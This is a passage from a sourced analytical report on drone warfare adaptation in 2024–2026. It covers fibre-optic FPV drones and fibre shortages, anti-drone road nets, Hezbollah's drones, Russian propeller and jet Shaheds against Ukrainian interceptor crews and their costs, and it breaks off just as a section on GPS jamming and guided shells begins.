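Since then both sides have mostly made the cable longer. The first models flew 5 to 15 kilometres. According to Molloy, the typical range in January 2026 was 15 to 25 kilometres. Molloy also cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres, and of Russian drones reaching 65, but these are the best cases. The blogger says military customers now order spools of 20 to 30 kilometres.

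### Where the fibre comes from

China makes more than half of the world's optical fibre, and both armies depend on it. Ukraine makes no fibre, and Russia had one plant, in Saransk, with a capacity of about four million kilometres a year. Ukrainian drones hit the plant in April and May 2025, and Russia now imports all its fibre from China, according to Digi24's *O componentă esențială folosită pe frontul din Ucraina și-a dublat prețul*, which relays reporting by the Kyiv Post and the Russian business daily Vedomosti.

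AI data centres also need optical fibre, and in early 2026 its price jumped. EMPR.media's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage* cites the drone maker VYRIY, which saw the price of a kilometre rise from about $4 to $29 in less than three months. Yevhen Sukhinin, founder of Ptashka Drones, had signed and paid for a contract at $5 a kilometre. The Chinese factory made the batch, then told him to pay another $20 a kilometre or take his money back. His company stopped accepting orders. Another firm, B-Drone, shut its winding workshop because larger manufacturers were buying all the fibre that reached Ukraine. VYRIY estimates that a new fibre plant would cost $60 million and take at least two years to build.

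Prices for drone fibre were still near $30 in November, the Financial Times reported, according to Fakti.bg's *Financial Times.: Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive*. The newspaper also reported that fibre for a 30-kilometre drone now costs almost $1,000, about three times as much as a Starlink satellite terminal, and that some Ukrainian manufacturers are switching from cable to Starlink, according to Report's *FT: Data centers and drones drive sharp rise in fiber-optic prices* (2026).

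The published quantities of fibre are much less reliable than the prices. Spider's Web's *Boom na AI uderza w Ukrainę. Brakuje banalnego podzespołu* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that Russia bought more than 60 million kilometres of fibre in 2025, over a tenth of world production. It also cites Chinese customs figures showing that Russia imported about 528,000 kilometres in August 2025. At that rate, Russia would import just over six million kilometres a year, a tenth of the reported total. The same article says that Russia and Ukraine together make about 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month, but a former Ukrainian defence minister claimed a higher figure for Ukraine alone. Even 50,000 drones a month, with 25 kilometres of cable each, would use only 15 million kilometres a year. Either Russia flies many more of these drones than anyone has counted, or the 60 million includes stockpiles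 and fibre for ordinary telephone networks.

Ukraine imported 116 kilometres of fibre directly from China that August, enough for about five drones. This figure understates its supply, because most of its fibre comes through intermediaries in Europe and the Gulf. But it does reflect a Russian advantage, since Moscow can buy in bulk directly from the factory while hundreds of Ukrainian companies compete for what is left.

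The shortage has created a new kind of work. Ukrainian firms save money by importing large reels of bare fibre and winding it onto drone spools themselves. Fibre is easy to damage during winding, and a flaw too small to see can cut the link in flight. Trained staff therefore have to run the machines, check the finished spools, and test some of them in flight on real drones. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage* adds that new workers have to practise on scarce fibre, and that even an automated line needs experienced people to supervise it.

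### Shotguns and cages

Fibre-optic drones have no radio link to jam, so a defender has to stop the drone itself. A soldier Molloy interviewed says it is nearly impossible to hit such a small target with an assault rifle when it is 300 metres away and moving at 60 kilometres an hour. Shotguns are much more likely to hit because they spread their pellets, and he reports a huge demand for hunting models. But they only work at short range, so stopping the drone depends on how early somebody notices it.

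That is usually late. Shai Kurianski of the Israeli firm Airwayz says in Diamond (2026), *Israel's military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah's latest threat*, that most soldiers get their warning when they hear the drone, three or four seconds before it arrives. At 60 kilometres an hour, it is then 50 to 70 metres away. He would like to give them 20 or 30 seconds, enough to take cover or raise a gun, which would mean warning them when the drone is 330 to 500 metres away. Kurianski sells detection software, but these distances follow simply from the drone's speed and the warning time.

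Defenders have to combine cameras, microphones, radar and lasers to detect drones that send no radio signals, because each sensor misses things the others catch. A drone the size of a dinner plate flying just above the ground is hard to pick up on radar and easy to lose against trees. Ukrainian soldiers have also used small motors to turn lines of barbed wire, which catch and snap any fibre lying across them.

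Vehicles carry their own protection, such as a metal cage a short distance from the armour that can catch a drone or set off its warhead too early. Russian crews started with cages, then added spines sticking out in all directions, and by November 2026 had added cheap green nylon nets. Axe (2026), in *Meet Russia's latest anti-drone armor*, thinks the nets may give a vehicle a few more minutes. That can help an assault vehicle that only needs to cross one field. Axe adds that the Ukrainians are willing to copy every attempt.

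### Nets over roads

Supply trucks have to use the same roads every day, so drone pilots can easily wait for them. Ukraine turns these roads into tunnels by hanging nets or wire mesh from poles and frames, above the road and along its sides. The mesh snags the propellers of both radio-controlled and fibre-optic drones before they can reach a vehicle. One such corridor in Kharkiv is 6.5 kilometres long and seven metres high.

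Ukraine's State Special Transport Service, a military body under the defence ministry, began installing anti-drone protection on roads in April 2025. By late November 2026 it had covered more than 2,200 kilometres, according to UNN's *More than 2,200 km of anti-drone protection has been installed*. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, had announced in February a plan to cover 4,000 kilometres by the end of the year, along with another 1.6 billion hryvnias from the state budget, or $37 million according to Mediafax's *Ucraina va instala plase anti-dronă pe 4.000 de kilometri de drumuri*.

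If that money were the whole budget for 4,000 kilometres, each kilometre would cost about $9,000, as much as six or seven fibre-optic drones. The true figure must be higher, since regional budgets pay for some of the nets and the soldiers' wages come from elsewhere. Even so, a kilometre of net costs little compared with the trucks that drive under it.

Officials have announced building rates that their own totals don't support. Fedorov said in February that the pace had risen from 5 kilometres a day to 12 and would reach 20 in March. The Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini reported his count for February, which was 125 kilometres, or about 5 a day. CNN Portugal's *Um gigantesco "túnel de proteção"* (2026) passes on a rate of 9.2 a day for June, but the running totals from before and after imply about 5. The announced rates may be those of the best days. Monthly totals are a better guide:

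| Period | New nets | Average per day | Old nets restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–December 2025 | 534 km | about 2 km | not given |
| February 2026 (to the 25th) | 125 km | 5 km | 55 km |
| May 2026 | 211 km | 6.8 km | 38 km |
| July 2026 | 215 km | 6.9 km | 16.5 km |
| October 2026 | 87 km | 2.8 km | not given |

The figures for 2025 and July come from volny.centrum.cz's *Ukrajina natahuje nad silnice sítě, chrání už 1 184 km tras*, those for May from Antena 3's *Ucraina a construit peste 820 de kilometri de tuneluri anti-drone*, and those for October from UA.News' *Anti-drone nets have already been installed along more than 1,640 km*.

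The last column is the most relevant to labour. In February, crews restored 44 kilometres of old net for every 100 kilometres of new net. By July, they restored only 8. Three months are too few to prove a seasonal pattern, but there are good reasons to expect one. Russian strikes damage the nets all year round, and winter weather adds to the damage. In January, gusts of wind broke the supports of some tunnels in the Zaporizhzhia region, and army engineers had to rebuild them in the snow. At the end of November, wet snow piled up on the mesh around Kharkiv until it sagged and tore. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) reports that road crews and soldiers there have to keep making repairs so that the supply routes stay open.

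The ministry records kilometres of netting, not the people who work on it, so there is no good estimate of the hours this takes. But the work grows in proportion to the length of the nets, because someone has to inspect each new stretch after every storm. Crews also repaired more than 720 kilometres of the roads underneath between April and October. In October the government approved a strategy for its defensive lines that runs to 2028. Fakti.bg's *The Distance from Kyiv to Paris* reports that the strategy sets common standards and requires a digital record of every structure, and concludes that netting roads has become a permanent task. Mukhina (2026) reads the strategy the same way in *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*.

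Russia has also been hanging nets around an oil depot in Velikie Luki. UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Braces for Escalated Drone Strikes With Netting Around Moscow Power Substation* reports that Russia is doing the same around electrical substations in Moscow.

### What attackers did about the nets

A net only protects the road underneath it. Attackers can hit the net itself, look for a gap, or wait where it ends, and fibre-optic drones are well suited to waiting because they can sit on the ground for a long time. Attackers can also use longer spools of fibre to reach further. Russia uses drones to hunt vehicles 15 to 30 kilometres behind the front, and for each kilometre of extra range, Ukraine has to cover another kilometre of every supply road, which takes more poles, mesh and repair crews.

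It is mostly unknown how well the nets work. The ministry calls them one layer of protection, not an impenetrable barrier, and says every covered kilometre saves soldiers' lives, but it gives no loss rates. A fair test would compare vehicles lost per thousand trips on similar roads with and without nets. Similar roads would be hard to find, because the army presumably covers the most dangerous ones first. A covered road could therefore have more losses than an uncovered one even if the net stopped most of the drones.

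Indirect evidence suggests that the nets help. Ukraine is still paying for them after a year and a half, and Russia is still attacking them. Trucks, ambulances and ground robots all use the covered routes, and the robots alone carried out more than 66,000 supply and evacuation missions in the first half of 2026. None of this shows what share of drones the nets stop.

### Hezbollah's drones in Lebanon

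The same weapon surprised Israel in March 2026, when Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militant group, began attacking Israeli troops in southern Lebanon with fibre-optic FPV drones. The drones cost an estimated $300 to $400 each and became Hezbollah's most prominent weapon after a ceasefire in April. Israel's Army Radio counted about 70 drones in two and a half weeks, 11 of which caused casualties, according to The Yeshiva World's *The IDF's Surprising Response To Hezbollah's Explosive-Drone Threat*. By late June the drones had killed at least 12 Israeli soldiers, a third of Israel's dead in Lebanon since March.

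Israel's army had relied on jamming. In late April it set up seven task forces, according to JNS's *IDF faces critical timeline to field solutions against Hezbollah's fiber-optic drones*. By early May it had given its troops 158,000 square metres of netting, ordered 188,000 more, and bought a first batch of hunting shotguns. The army estimated that shotguns could cut a soldier's chance of being hit by as much as 80 per cent, but field testing wasn't finished. The first delivery of netting would have roofed about 16 kilometres of road 10 metres wide, a short stretch by Ukrainian standards.

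These physical defences took Israel about two months. Ukraine's road-net programme started 13 months after the first documented Russian fibre-optic drone, and eight months after Russia began using them in numbers. Israel could move faster because it was copying known defences on a much smaller scale. It had also had two years to prepare, yet a senior security official still called the drones "quite a surprise". The designs and countermeasures were public, but Israel didn't start the work until it had suffered casualties of its own.

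Progress on detection was slower. The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reports progress against Hezbollah drones* said in early June that some systems were already in the field. Three weeks later, Diamond found that the army had not disclosed whether or how it had improved its ability to spot the drones.

Fibre-optic drones have spread beyond Lebanon. The Atlantic Council mentions reports of them among Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and the Chinese army, and 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* adds the Sahel. Little public evidence shows how defenders in those places have responded.

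### One design for more than two years

By the usual estimates, a new measure in this war lasts weeks or months. The fibre-optic link has lasted more than two and a half years, and nobody has found an electronic way to break it. Nets and shotguns stop some drones but haven't made the cable ineffective, so this adaptation cycle may still be open. Pilots in 2026 use the same basic idea that Beskrestnov identified in 2024, with a longer spool. That counts against the claim that a drone force stays useful only through constant redesign.

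Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, draws a different lesson in an essay that the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg relays. He sees the return to cable as an admission that remotely controlled weapons are inherently vulnerable through the link to their operators, and he expects drones to become one more ordinary weapon, as the tank did. He is right that the cable is a retreat of sorts, because the drone gave up speed and agility, but the change worked. The weak points are now the glass fibre, which soldiers have to catch or cut by hand, and the fibre supply, which another country controls.

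Most of the work around the cable is now winding and testing spools, hanging nets, and rehanging them after storms, with little redesign. A force could go a long time without new ideas and still need thousands of people for this work. If they stopped, the supply roads would be exposed to drones within a season, even if Russia changed nothing.

Armies also still need jamming crews. The Kompyuternoe Obozrenie blogger remembers soldiers telling him that everything would soon fly on cable and nobody would need jammers. If they had thrown the jammers away, cheap radio drones would have worked perfectly again. He now expects both armies to return to radio because of the price of fibre, which he thinks could double to $70 a kilometre.

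## Shahed-type drones, interceptor drones and jet engines

The contest over long-range drones began in autumn 2022 and has lasted longer than the exchanges at the front. It is easier to measure, because Ukraine's air force publishes how many drones Russia launches and how many Ukraine stops. Outsiders can't check these counts, and the drones "stopped" include those sent off course by jamming as well as those shot down. The counts are probably better evidence of changes from month to month than of the exact rate in any month.

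### Propeller drones and machine guns

The original Shahed-136 has a small piston engine and a propeller. It can carry 50 kilograms for up to 2,000 kilometres, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's experience priceless as Iran war sees long-range strike drones go global*. Russia soon began building its own version, the Geran-2, at Yelabuga in the Tatarstan region. The Geran-2 flies at up to about 185 kilometres an hour.

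Ukraine had few ways to stop the first Shahed-type drones, and some of its air defence missiles cost more than 20 times as much as the drone. It sent out mobile fire groups, which are soldiers with machine guns on trucks. The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv’s air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026) describes a group of three men with a heavy machine gun and a thermal camera. A command post tells them a drone's direction, height and distance. They still have to find it themselves, because its real position can differ from the reported one, and aim at where it will be when the bullets arrive. One of the soldiers says that making the calculations is the difficult part. A Geran-2 flies at 51 metres a second, so if the bullets take a second and a half to reach it, the gunner has to aim about 77 metres in front.

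Russia responded mainly by building more drones. Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) puts Russian launches at about 2,800 in 2023 and more than 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026. In The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), Kyle Glen, who monitors the drone campaign for the Centre for Information Resilience, says launches rose from around 400 a month before the summer of 2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026. Many of the drones flew above 500 metres, where the gun teams were less effective.

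### How a crew intercepts a drone

In April 2024 Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence technology programme, opened a competition for interceptor drones. Entries had to catch targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour. A Geran-2 can fly faster than that, so the requirement suits Russia's reconnaissance drones better. Ukrainian soldiers had started by intercepting reconnaissance drones, ramming them with ordinary FPV drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026).

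Crews still hunt reconnaissance drones with fixed-wing interceptors, which look like small aeroplanes. These interceptors can fly for over an hour but reach only 160 to 180 kilometres an hour, and each catapult launch takes about 15 minutes to prepare. Crews use faster multicopters against Shaheds. One of the best known is the Sting, a bullet-shaped quadcopter with a 3D-printed body. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (2026) gives its top speed as 315 kilometres an hour and its range as up to 25 kilometres.

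An interception starts with radar, which finds the drone from tens of kilometres away and measures its height. The same radar has to track the interceptor so the crew can see both. Data from dozens of radars goes to situation centres, where officers decide which crew, gun or missile battery should engage each target. The interceptor crews are already in position by then, because a multicopter's battery runs down so quickly that the aircraft has to launch close to the Shahed's path.

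Each crew has three or four people. An engineer fits the warhead and a technician prepares the interceptor, which can take off within a minute of reaching its launch pad. The pilot flies the interceptor by camera, and the navigator tracks the target and guides the pilot towards it until it appears on the screen. In the last seconds the pilot flies alongside the Shahed or slightly ahead of it and sets off the warhead. Crews try to destroy the Shahed in the air, because it may explode on the ground if they only knock it off course. At a training site that LB.ua (2026) visited, crew members learn each other's jobs so that a pilot can fix a drone when the technician is away.

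Bower and Martire (2026), both US Army soldiers, describe taking the Ukrainian course for another interceptor, the P1-SUN, in *Interceptor Training and Employment*. They joined 30 to 40 people who had just finished three weeks of FPV training. The course opened with an obstacle flight, which nearly half the class failed. Those who passed spent four days flying loops of about 10 kilometres, each working twice a day as pilot and twice as navigator. Some then failed the written or the flying test. Bower and Martire think the navigator should ideally be more experienced than the pilot, because the navigator manages the route and timing and, later in the course, keeps the antenna pointed at the drone. They also found that only six to eight of these drones could fly in one area before their video links interfered with each other, which limits how many crews a commander can add.

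### The 95 per cent peak

By January 2026 Ukraine was making around 1,000 interceptors a day, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. In March interceptors brought down more than 33,000 drones of all types. At most about a fifth of those can have been Shahed-type, since Russia was launching roughly 6,000 Shahed-type drones a month. But WSFL-TV's *Ukraine to share drone-hunting tactics with Gulf nations facing Iranian attacks* reports that Ukrainian officials attributed about 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv to interceptors.

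Ukraine intercepts around 90 per cent of propeller drones, according to a Reuters report carried by Outlook India. The Kyiv Independent's figure of 95 per cent is a peak, so the two are compatible. Both figures cover every kind of defence, including guns and jamming.

Russia also made many smaller changes. It flew some Shaheds at about 100 metres, where trees and hills hide them from radar. It added decoys called Gerbera and Parody, which draw fire away from the armed drones. Some Shaheds got rear-view cameras and swerved when an interceptor came up behind. Others got mesh radios that let an operator in Russia steer them in flight. An officer in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade told Ukrainska Pravda that operators could steer only a small proportion of Shaheds, and that most still followed a programmed route.

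Ukraine meanwhile moved pilots away from the launch sites. In April 2026 a pilot destroyed two Shaheds from 500 kilometres away, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Pilot Sets World Record*. EOKHUB mentions an experiment that month in which another pilot flew a Sting from 2,000 kilometres away. Working remotely, a skilled pilot can defend several regions without driving between them, but somebody at the launch site still has to assemble the drone, fit its warhead and set up the antennas.

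### Jet engines

Russia had been flying some Gerans with jet engines for at least a year. The Zambian Observer's *Ukrainian Drone Pilots Admit Struggling to Catch Russia’s New High-Speed Jet Drones* (2026) reports about 180 in 2025 and more than 1,400 in the first half of 2026. The source is not strong, but its totals fit the Ukrainian military data that Reuters saw. Those data show about 450 launches of drones flying between 240 and 500 kilometres an hour in June, and about 2,850 in August. Ukraine's air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that July had five times as many jet drones as June, which would make about 2,250.

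The Geran-4 can reach 500 kilometres an hour and the Geran-5 about 600. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in August that Russia was making around 3,000 of the two models a month, more than its output of propeller-driven Geran-2s. Bohdan Dolintse, an aviation expert quoted in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026), said in November that 3,000 a month was Russia's target for the end of the year and that it might lack the capacity to reach it. The number of launches fits the intelligence estimate better, since Ihnat counted more than 3,500 in September and Russia could hardly have kept that up from stock.

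Jet drones cost more and are harder to build, and Glen thinks this is why total launches fell after May, to under 5,000 in July. But in the week of 22 to 28 November, Russia launched about 273 drones of all types a day, compared with about 240 a day in May. If that week was typical, Russia had regained its earlier numbers with much faster drones.

A rough calculation can show the effect on the defenders. Suppose radar detects a drone 30 kilometres before it crosses the line a crew is guarding, and the crew needs two minutes to get its orders and launch an interceptor that flies at 320 kilometres an hour.

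| | Geran-2, 185 km/h | Geran-4, 500 km/h | Geran-5, 600 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to the line | 9.7 min | 3.6 min | 3 min |
| Time left after launch | 7.7 min | 1.6 min | 1 min |
| Distance the interceptor can fly in that time | 41 km | 8.5 km | 5.3 km |

The battery and radio link limit the interceptor's range to about 25 kilometres, so against a Geran-2 the crew could guard a strip 50 kilometres wide, 25 on each side. Against a Geran-4 the strip shrinks to 17 kilometres, and against a Geran-5 to 11. Guarding the same front would then take three to five times as many crews, even if every interceptor hit.

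An interceptor that misses the point where it was meant to meet a Geran-4 can't catch up, because the Geran-4 flies 180 kilometres an hour faster. The same interceptor is 135 kilometres an hour faster than a Geran-2. Operators quoted by The Zambian Observer say that an interceptor should be at least 25 per cent faster than its target, which means 625 kilometres an hour for a Geran-4 and 750 for a Geran-5. One squadron commander said his successes depended on luck, the pilot's skill, and the drone slowing down to turn. Another commander interviewed by Reuters said Russia has since been fitting its drones with sensors that detect an approaching object and make the drone speed up.

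A slower interceptor can still hit a jet drone from the front, and Ukraine's air force reports some successes, but the pilot has much less time to steer than in a chase. A pilot who first sees the target at 500 metres has about 13 seconds when chasing a Geran-2 from behind and just over two seconds when meeting a Geran-4 head-on.

Gun teams lost even more time. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut the teams' reaction time from about a minute to six seconds. Speed alone would cut it only to about 20 seconds. The rest of the reduction may come from height, because a gun can reach less of a drone's path when the drone flies higher. Some jet drones fly at 5 to 6 kilometres, beyond the reach of machine guns.

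### The search for a faster interceptor

Ukrainian firms knew that jet drones were coming. An engineer on one interceptor programme told The Kyiv Independent that Russia's slow introduction of them had given his team warning. *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that eight manufacturers described their interceptors as ready in the winter before the mass attacks, but combat showed that they weren't.

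The problem had already appeared in early July, when the military gathered a large group of producers for a test. Two people familiar with the test told Reuters that several interceptors became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres an hour, and that others crashed into fields and forests. Making interceptors faster therefore took more than a stronger motor. In *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones* (Adamowski, 2026), Andrii Oliinyk of the manufacturer General Cherry says his company had to change its interceptor's frame and use more heat-resistant materials to reach about 450 kilometres an hour, which is still slower than a Geran-4.

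Other firms fitted jet engines to their interceptors. *Firebolt Engineering’s jet interceptor destroys Shahed-class target in combat conditions* reports the first confirmed kill by the Griffen, a British-Ukrainian jet that flies at more than 350 kilometres an hour. On 21 August the defence ministry announced, without giving its speed, that the first jet interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, had entered service. The Griffen's kill came earlier, but in a trial rather than in official service.

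By September, more than 60 companies were working on ways to stop jet drones, but only a handful had shown results. By 18 October, seven types of interceptor had brought down jet drones, according to Andrii Hrytseniuk, then head of Brave1. The government had ordered more than 1,000 of the new interceptors, but their makers were still expanding production, and Russia launched more than 1,000 jet drones in one week of November.

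### How many jet drones Ukraine stops

Ukraine's results improved a good deal between July and November 2026:

| Period | Jet drones launched | Stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | about 2,250 | not given | about 40% |
| August | 2,800 | not given | about 60% |
| September | over 3,500 | 1,935 | about 55% |
| 14–24 October | not given | not given | about 74% |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 871 | 77% |

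The July and August rates are Ihnat's, from UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*. The September rate is the number of kills in UA.News' *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h* (2026) divided by Ihnat's count of launches. It matches the 55 per cent in UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026), although that article counted only 2,730 launches, apparently because the month wasn't over. The October rate is from the Institute for the Study of War, cited in UNN's *Starshield outages reduced the Ukrainian Armed Forces' interception of Russian drones* (2026), and the November figures are from Ukraine's General Staff, cited in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

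Reported interception rates are higher for single days and lower for longer periods. Ukraine stopped 84 per cent of the jet drones in the attacks it reported on 30 September, a record at the time, and Ihnat later mentioned 85 per cent. The General Staff's figure for the three months to late October was nearly 60 per cent, and it covered only the Geran-4, not the faster Geran-5, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. Zelensky told the BBC in late November that Ukraine was stopping about 70 per cent, which may be a rounded figure for a longer period than the General Staff's week.

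The October figures are harder to reconcile. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the interception rate slipped only from 77 to 74 per cent in the middle of the month, but Katola (2026) reports in *From laser to F-16 cannon* that a third of October's jet drones got through. If Russia launched evenly through the month and the rate held at 77 per cent until the 13th, it would have had to fall below 40 per cent in the last week to bring the month's average down to two-thirds. No other figure suggests such a drop, and on 3 November the rate was 76 per cent. The two sources probably count some drones differently.

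Interceptor drones cannot explain all of the improvement. Defence24 estimates that they stopped only about 10 per cent of the jet drones Russia launched in the summer, roughly 300. If Ukraine stopped 60 per cent in August by all methods, interceptors accounted for one in six of those. The General Staff credits fighter aircraft with a significant role. Their pilots are running short of missiles and increasingly have to use cannon, at the risk of hitting debris from the drone. The Institute for the Study of War thinks interceptors have been the most successful method. But satellite-link restrictions hampered many of them in mid-October, and the overall rate fell by only three points, less than one would expect if interceptors accounted for most of the drones stopped.

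Ihnat instead attributes the improvement to the crews' growing experience. He said in October that the number of available weapons was not increasing. If so, much of the rise from 40 per cent came from people using the same weapons better, for example by placing crews differently or learning when a jet drone slows down. But Ihnat is also appealing for more missiles, so he has some reason to play down the supply. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) says that Ukraine has not disclosed what changed, and that the most likely cause is a reorganisation of the interceptor units.

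A rate of 77 per cent is still a serious setback from 95 per cent. If Ukraine had stopped 95 per cent of the drones throughout May, about 375 would have got through that month. About 325 got through in the week of 22 to 28 November alone. Some were decoys, and 255 were jet drones. Zelensky's goal is to stop more than 90 per cent. By that standard, Ukraine had not finished adapting almost five months after the mass launches began in July. It had taken Ukraine about two years to get from the interceptor competition to its best results against propeller drones.

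Ukraine can't retire its older defences, because Russia still launches propeller drones in large numbers. The electronic warfare officer "Secret" works in a unit that studies drone wreckage to see which antennas and components Russia is using. He compares his work to renovating an apartment without ever stripping off the old wallpaper, when the style changes every three to six months and each new layer is expensive.

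### What a kill costs

Interceptors became popular partly because they are cheap. The expected cost of a kill is the price of one interceptor divided by the chance that it hits. A Sting costs about $2,300, so each kill costs $4,600 at a 50 per cent chance and $23,000 at 10 per cent. Both are below the price of a propeller-driven Shahed, which WSFL-TV puts at about $35,000. A kill would cost more than the Shahed only if fewer than about one in 15 Stings hit.

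Faster interceptors change the cost comparison. Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție* reports that the company F-Drones hopes to sell a jet interceptor for about $7,000, compared with $20,000 to $70,000 for other fast models and about $1 million for an air-to-air missile fired from an F-16.

| Price of one interceptor | Cost per kill at 50% | Cost per kill at 10% |
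|---|---|---|
| $2,300 | $4,600 | $23,000 |
| $7,000 | $14,000 | $70,000 |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| $70,000 | $140,000 | $700,000 |

Even the cheapest of the other fast interceptors, at $20,000, would have to hit more than 57 per cent of the time to cost less per kill than a $35,000 drone. Jet drones cost Russia more than propeller ones, so the hit rate needed against them is lower, but it is unclear by how much. Published prices for the propeller-driven Shahed alone range from $20,000 to $50,000.

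The 10 per cent in this example is the chance that one interceptor hits, which is different from Defence24's estimate that interceptors stopped 10 per cent of the jet drones. If 3,000 jet drones had attacked and crews had destroyed 300 of them with 600 interceptors, the interceptors would have stopped 10 per cent of the attack while hitting half the time. Many jet drones may have passed where no crew could reach them.

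The formula also leaves out most of the cost of the defence. Ukraine has more than 1,000 trained interceptor crews, or 3,000 to 4,000 people, and it has to pay and feed them even on nights when no drone comes. It also needs radars, situation centres, vehicles and instructors. Decoys raise the cost of destroying each armed drone. If two in five targets are decoys and crews can't tell them from armed drones, that cost rises from $4,600 to about $7,700.

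The time available for launches also matters. An interceptor with a 10 per cent chance of hitting needs ten launches on average for each kill. A crew with time for only two would stop 19 per cent of drones, though its cost per kill would still look low. On the other hand, a $70,000 interceptor may be worth firing if the drone is heading for a power station. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, thinks the main danger of jet-powered drones is that they threaten the cheap layer of air defence that keeps the rest affordable.

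### Ukrainian interceptors in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and Shahed drones at targets across the Middle East. Drones hit the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and several other countries. American forces reportedly used 800 Patriot missiles in three days, which cost $3 million to $4 million each, according to The National's *How Ukraine became the go-to nation for interceptor drones in the Gulf* (2026).

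Ukraine had already spent years working on the same problem. In March it sent teams to Qatar, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to train local forces, and Zelensky offered the Gulf states up to 1,000 interceptors a day. Ukrainian specialists and interceptors also helped protect American bases. The Russian magazine Profil, citing Reuters, reports that the United States used Sky Map, a Ukrainian counter-drone system, at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia.

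The interceptor drones were easy to supply. SkyFall, which makes the P1-SUN, said it could build tens of thousands a month, more than Ukraine was ordering. *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reports that SkyFall had agreed to sell its interceptors in the Gulf only to the Emirates. When the first ones were delivered, there was a critical shortage of operators, and the interceptors were not fully integrated with the country's other defences. Connor Hunter of the British risk consultancy Securewest International had told The National that the Gulf states needed the expertise of Ukraine's drone operators more than its technology.

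None of these accounts gives the number of Iranian drones the Ukrainian interceptors destroyed, so it's hard to judge how much the shortage mattered. Bower and Martire had warned that month that nobody could buy this capability ready-made. Their list of what an army needs includes pilot-navigator teams covering overlapping areas, a network to detect drones and pass on their positions, and a way to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft. Ukraine could send instructors for the teams, but the Gulf states would have to find and train the pilots themselves, and the radar network and situation centres that Ukrainian teams use remained in Ukraine.

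Ukraine's crews had also worked with the companies that made their drones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes soldiers of the 127th Brigade in Kharkiv testing a local firm's winged interceptor in combat and reporting problems directly to its engineers. The soldiers' families live in the city, under Shahed attacks. A buyer in Abu Dhabi gets the current model without these regular combat test results. Bower and Martire want the US Army to keep rotating soldiers through Ukrainian units and companies, which would give it regular access to what those crews learn.

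## Updates made far from the front: guided shells, Starlink terminals and warships

Ukrainian interceptor crews can report a fault straight to the engineers who built the drone, but soldiers using other equipment often can't. A gunner can't rewrite the software inside an American shell, and a drone pilot can't change the rules of the satellite network that carries his signal. The crews of US destroyers in the Red Sea also depended on specialists on the other side of the world, although many of them worked for the same navy.

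### How satellite navigation fails

A satellite-navigation receiver finds its position by timing radio signals from at least four satellites. Each signal carries the time it left the satellite. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the delay gives the distance. Three distances would fix the position if the receiver had a perfect clock, and the fourth lets it correct its clock's error.

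GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is easy to jam because its satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away. Each sends the equivalent of roughly 500 watts towards the Earth. A 10-watt jammer 20 kilometres from a shell has a fiftieth of the power but is 1,000 times closer. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the jammer's noise arrives 20,000 times as strong as the satellite's signal. Receivers are programmed with the satellites' codes and can pick them out of noise thousands of times stronger, and military receivers do this better than civilian ones. But noise from a 1,000-watt jammer on a truck at the same distance would be two million times as strong as the signal. Hills often shield a low-flying drone from a jammer, but they give little protection to a shell several kilometres up.

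Spoofing needs less power than jamming but more skill. The enemy transmits an imitation of the satellites' signals with the timing slightly wrong. If one signal seems to arrive a millionth of a second late, the receiver places that satellite 300 metres too far away and miscalculates its own position. Military codes are secret and hard to imitate, but an enemy can record the real signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. When a receiver loses its position to jamming, the guidance system can switch to a backup, but under spoofing it may keep steering towards the wrong place.

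The usual backup is inertial navigation, in which sensors measure the weapon's acceleration and a computer works out how far it has moved since its last known position. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration makes the position wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. For illustration, an error of 0.1 metres per second squared, about 1 per cent of gravity, would put a shell 5 metres off after 10 seconds without satellites, 45 metres off after 30 seconds and 180 metres off after a minute. The position error therefore depends heavily on how early in the flight the jamming begins.

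### What happened to Excalibur

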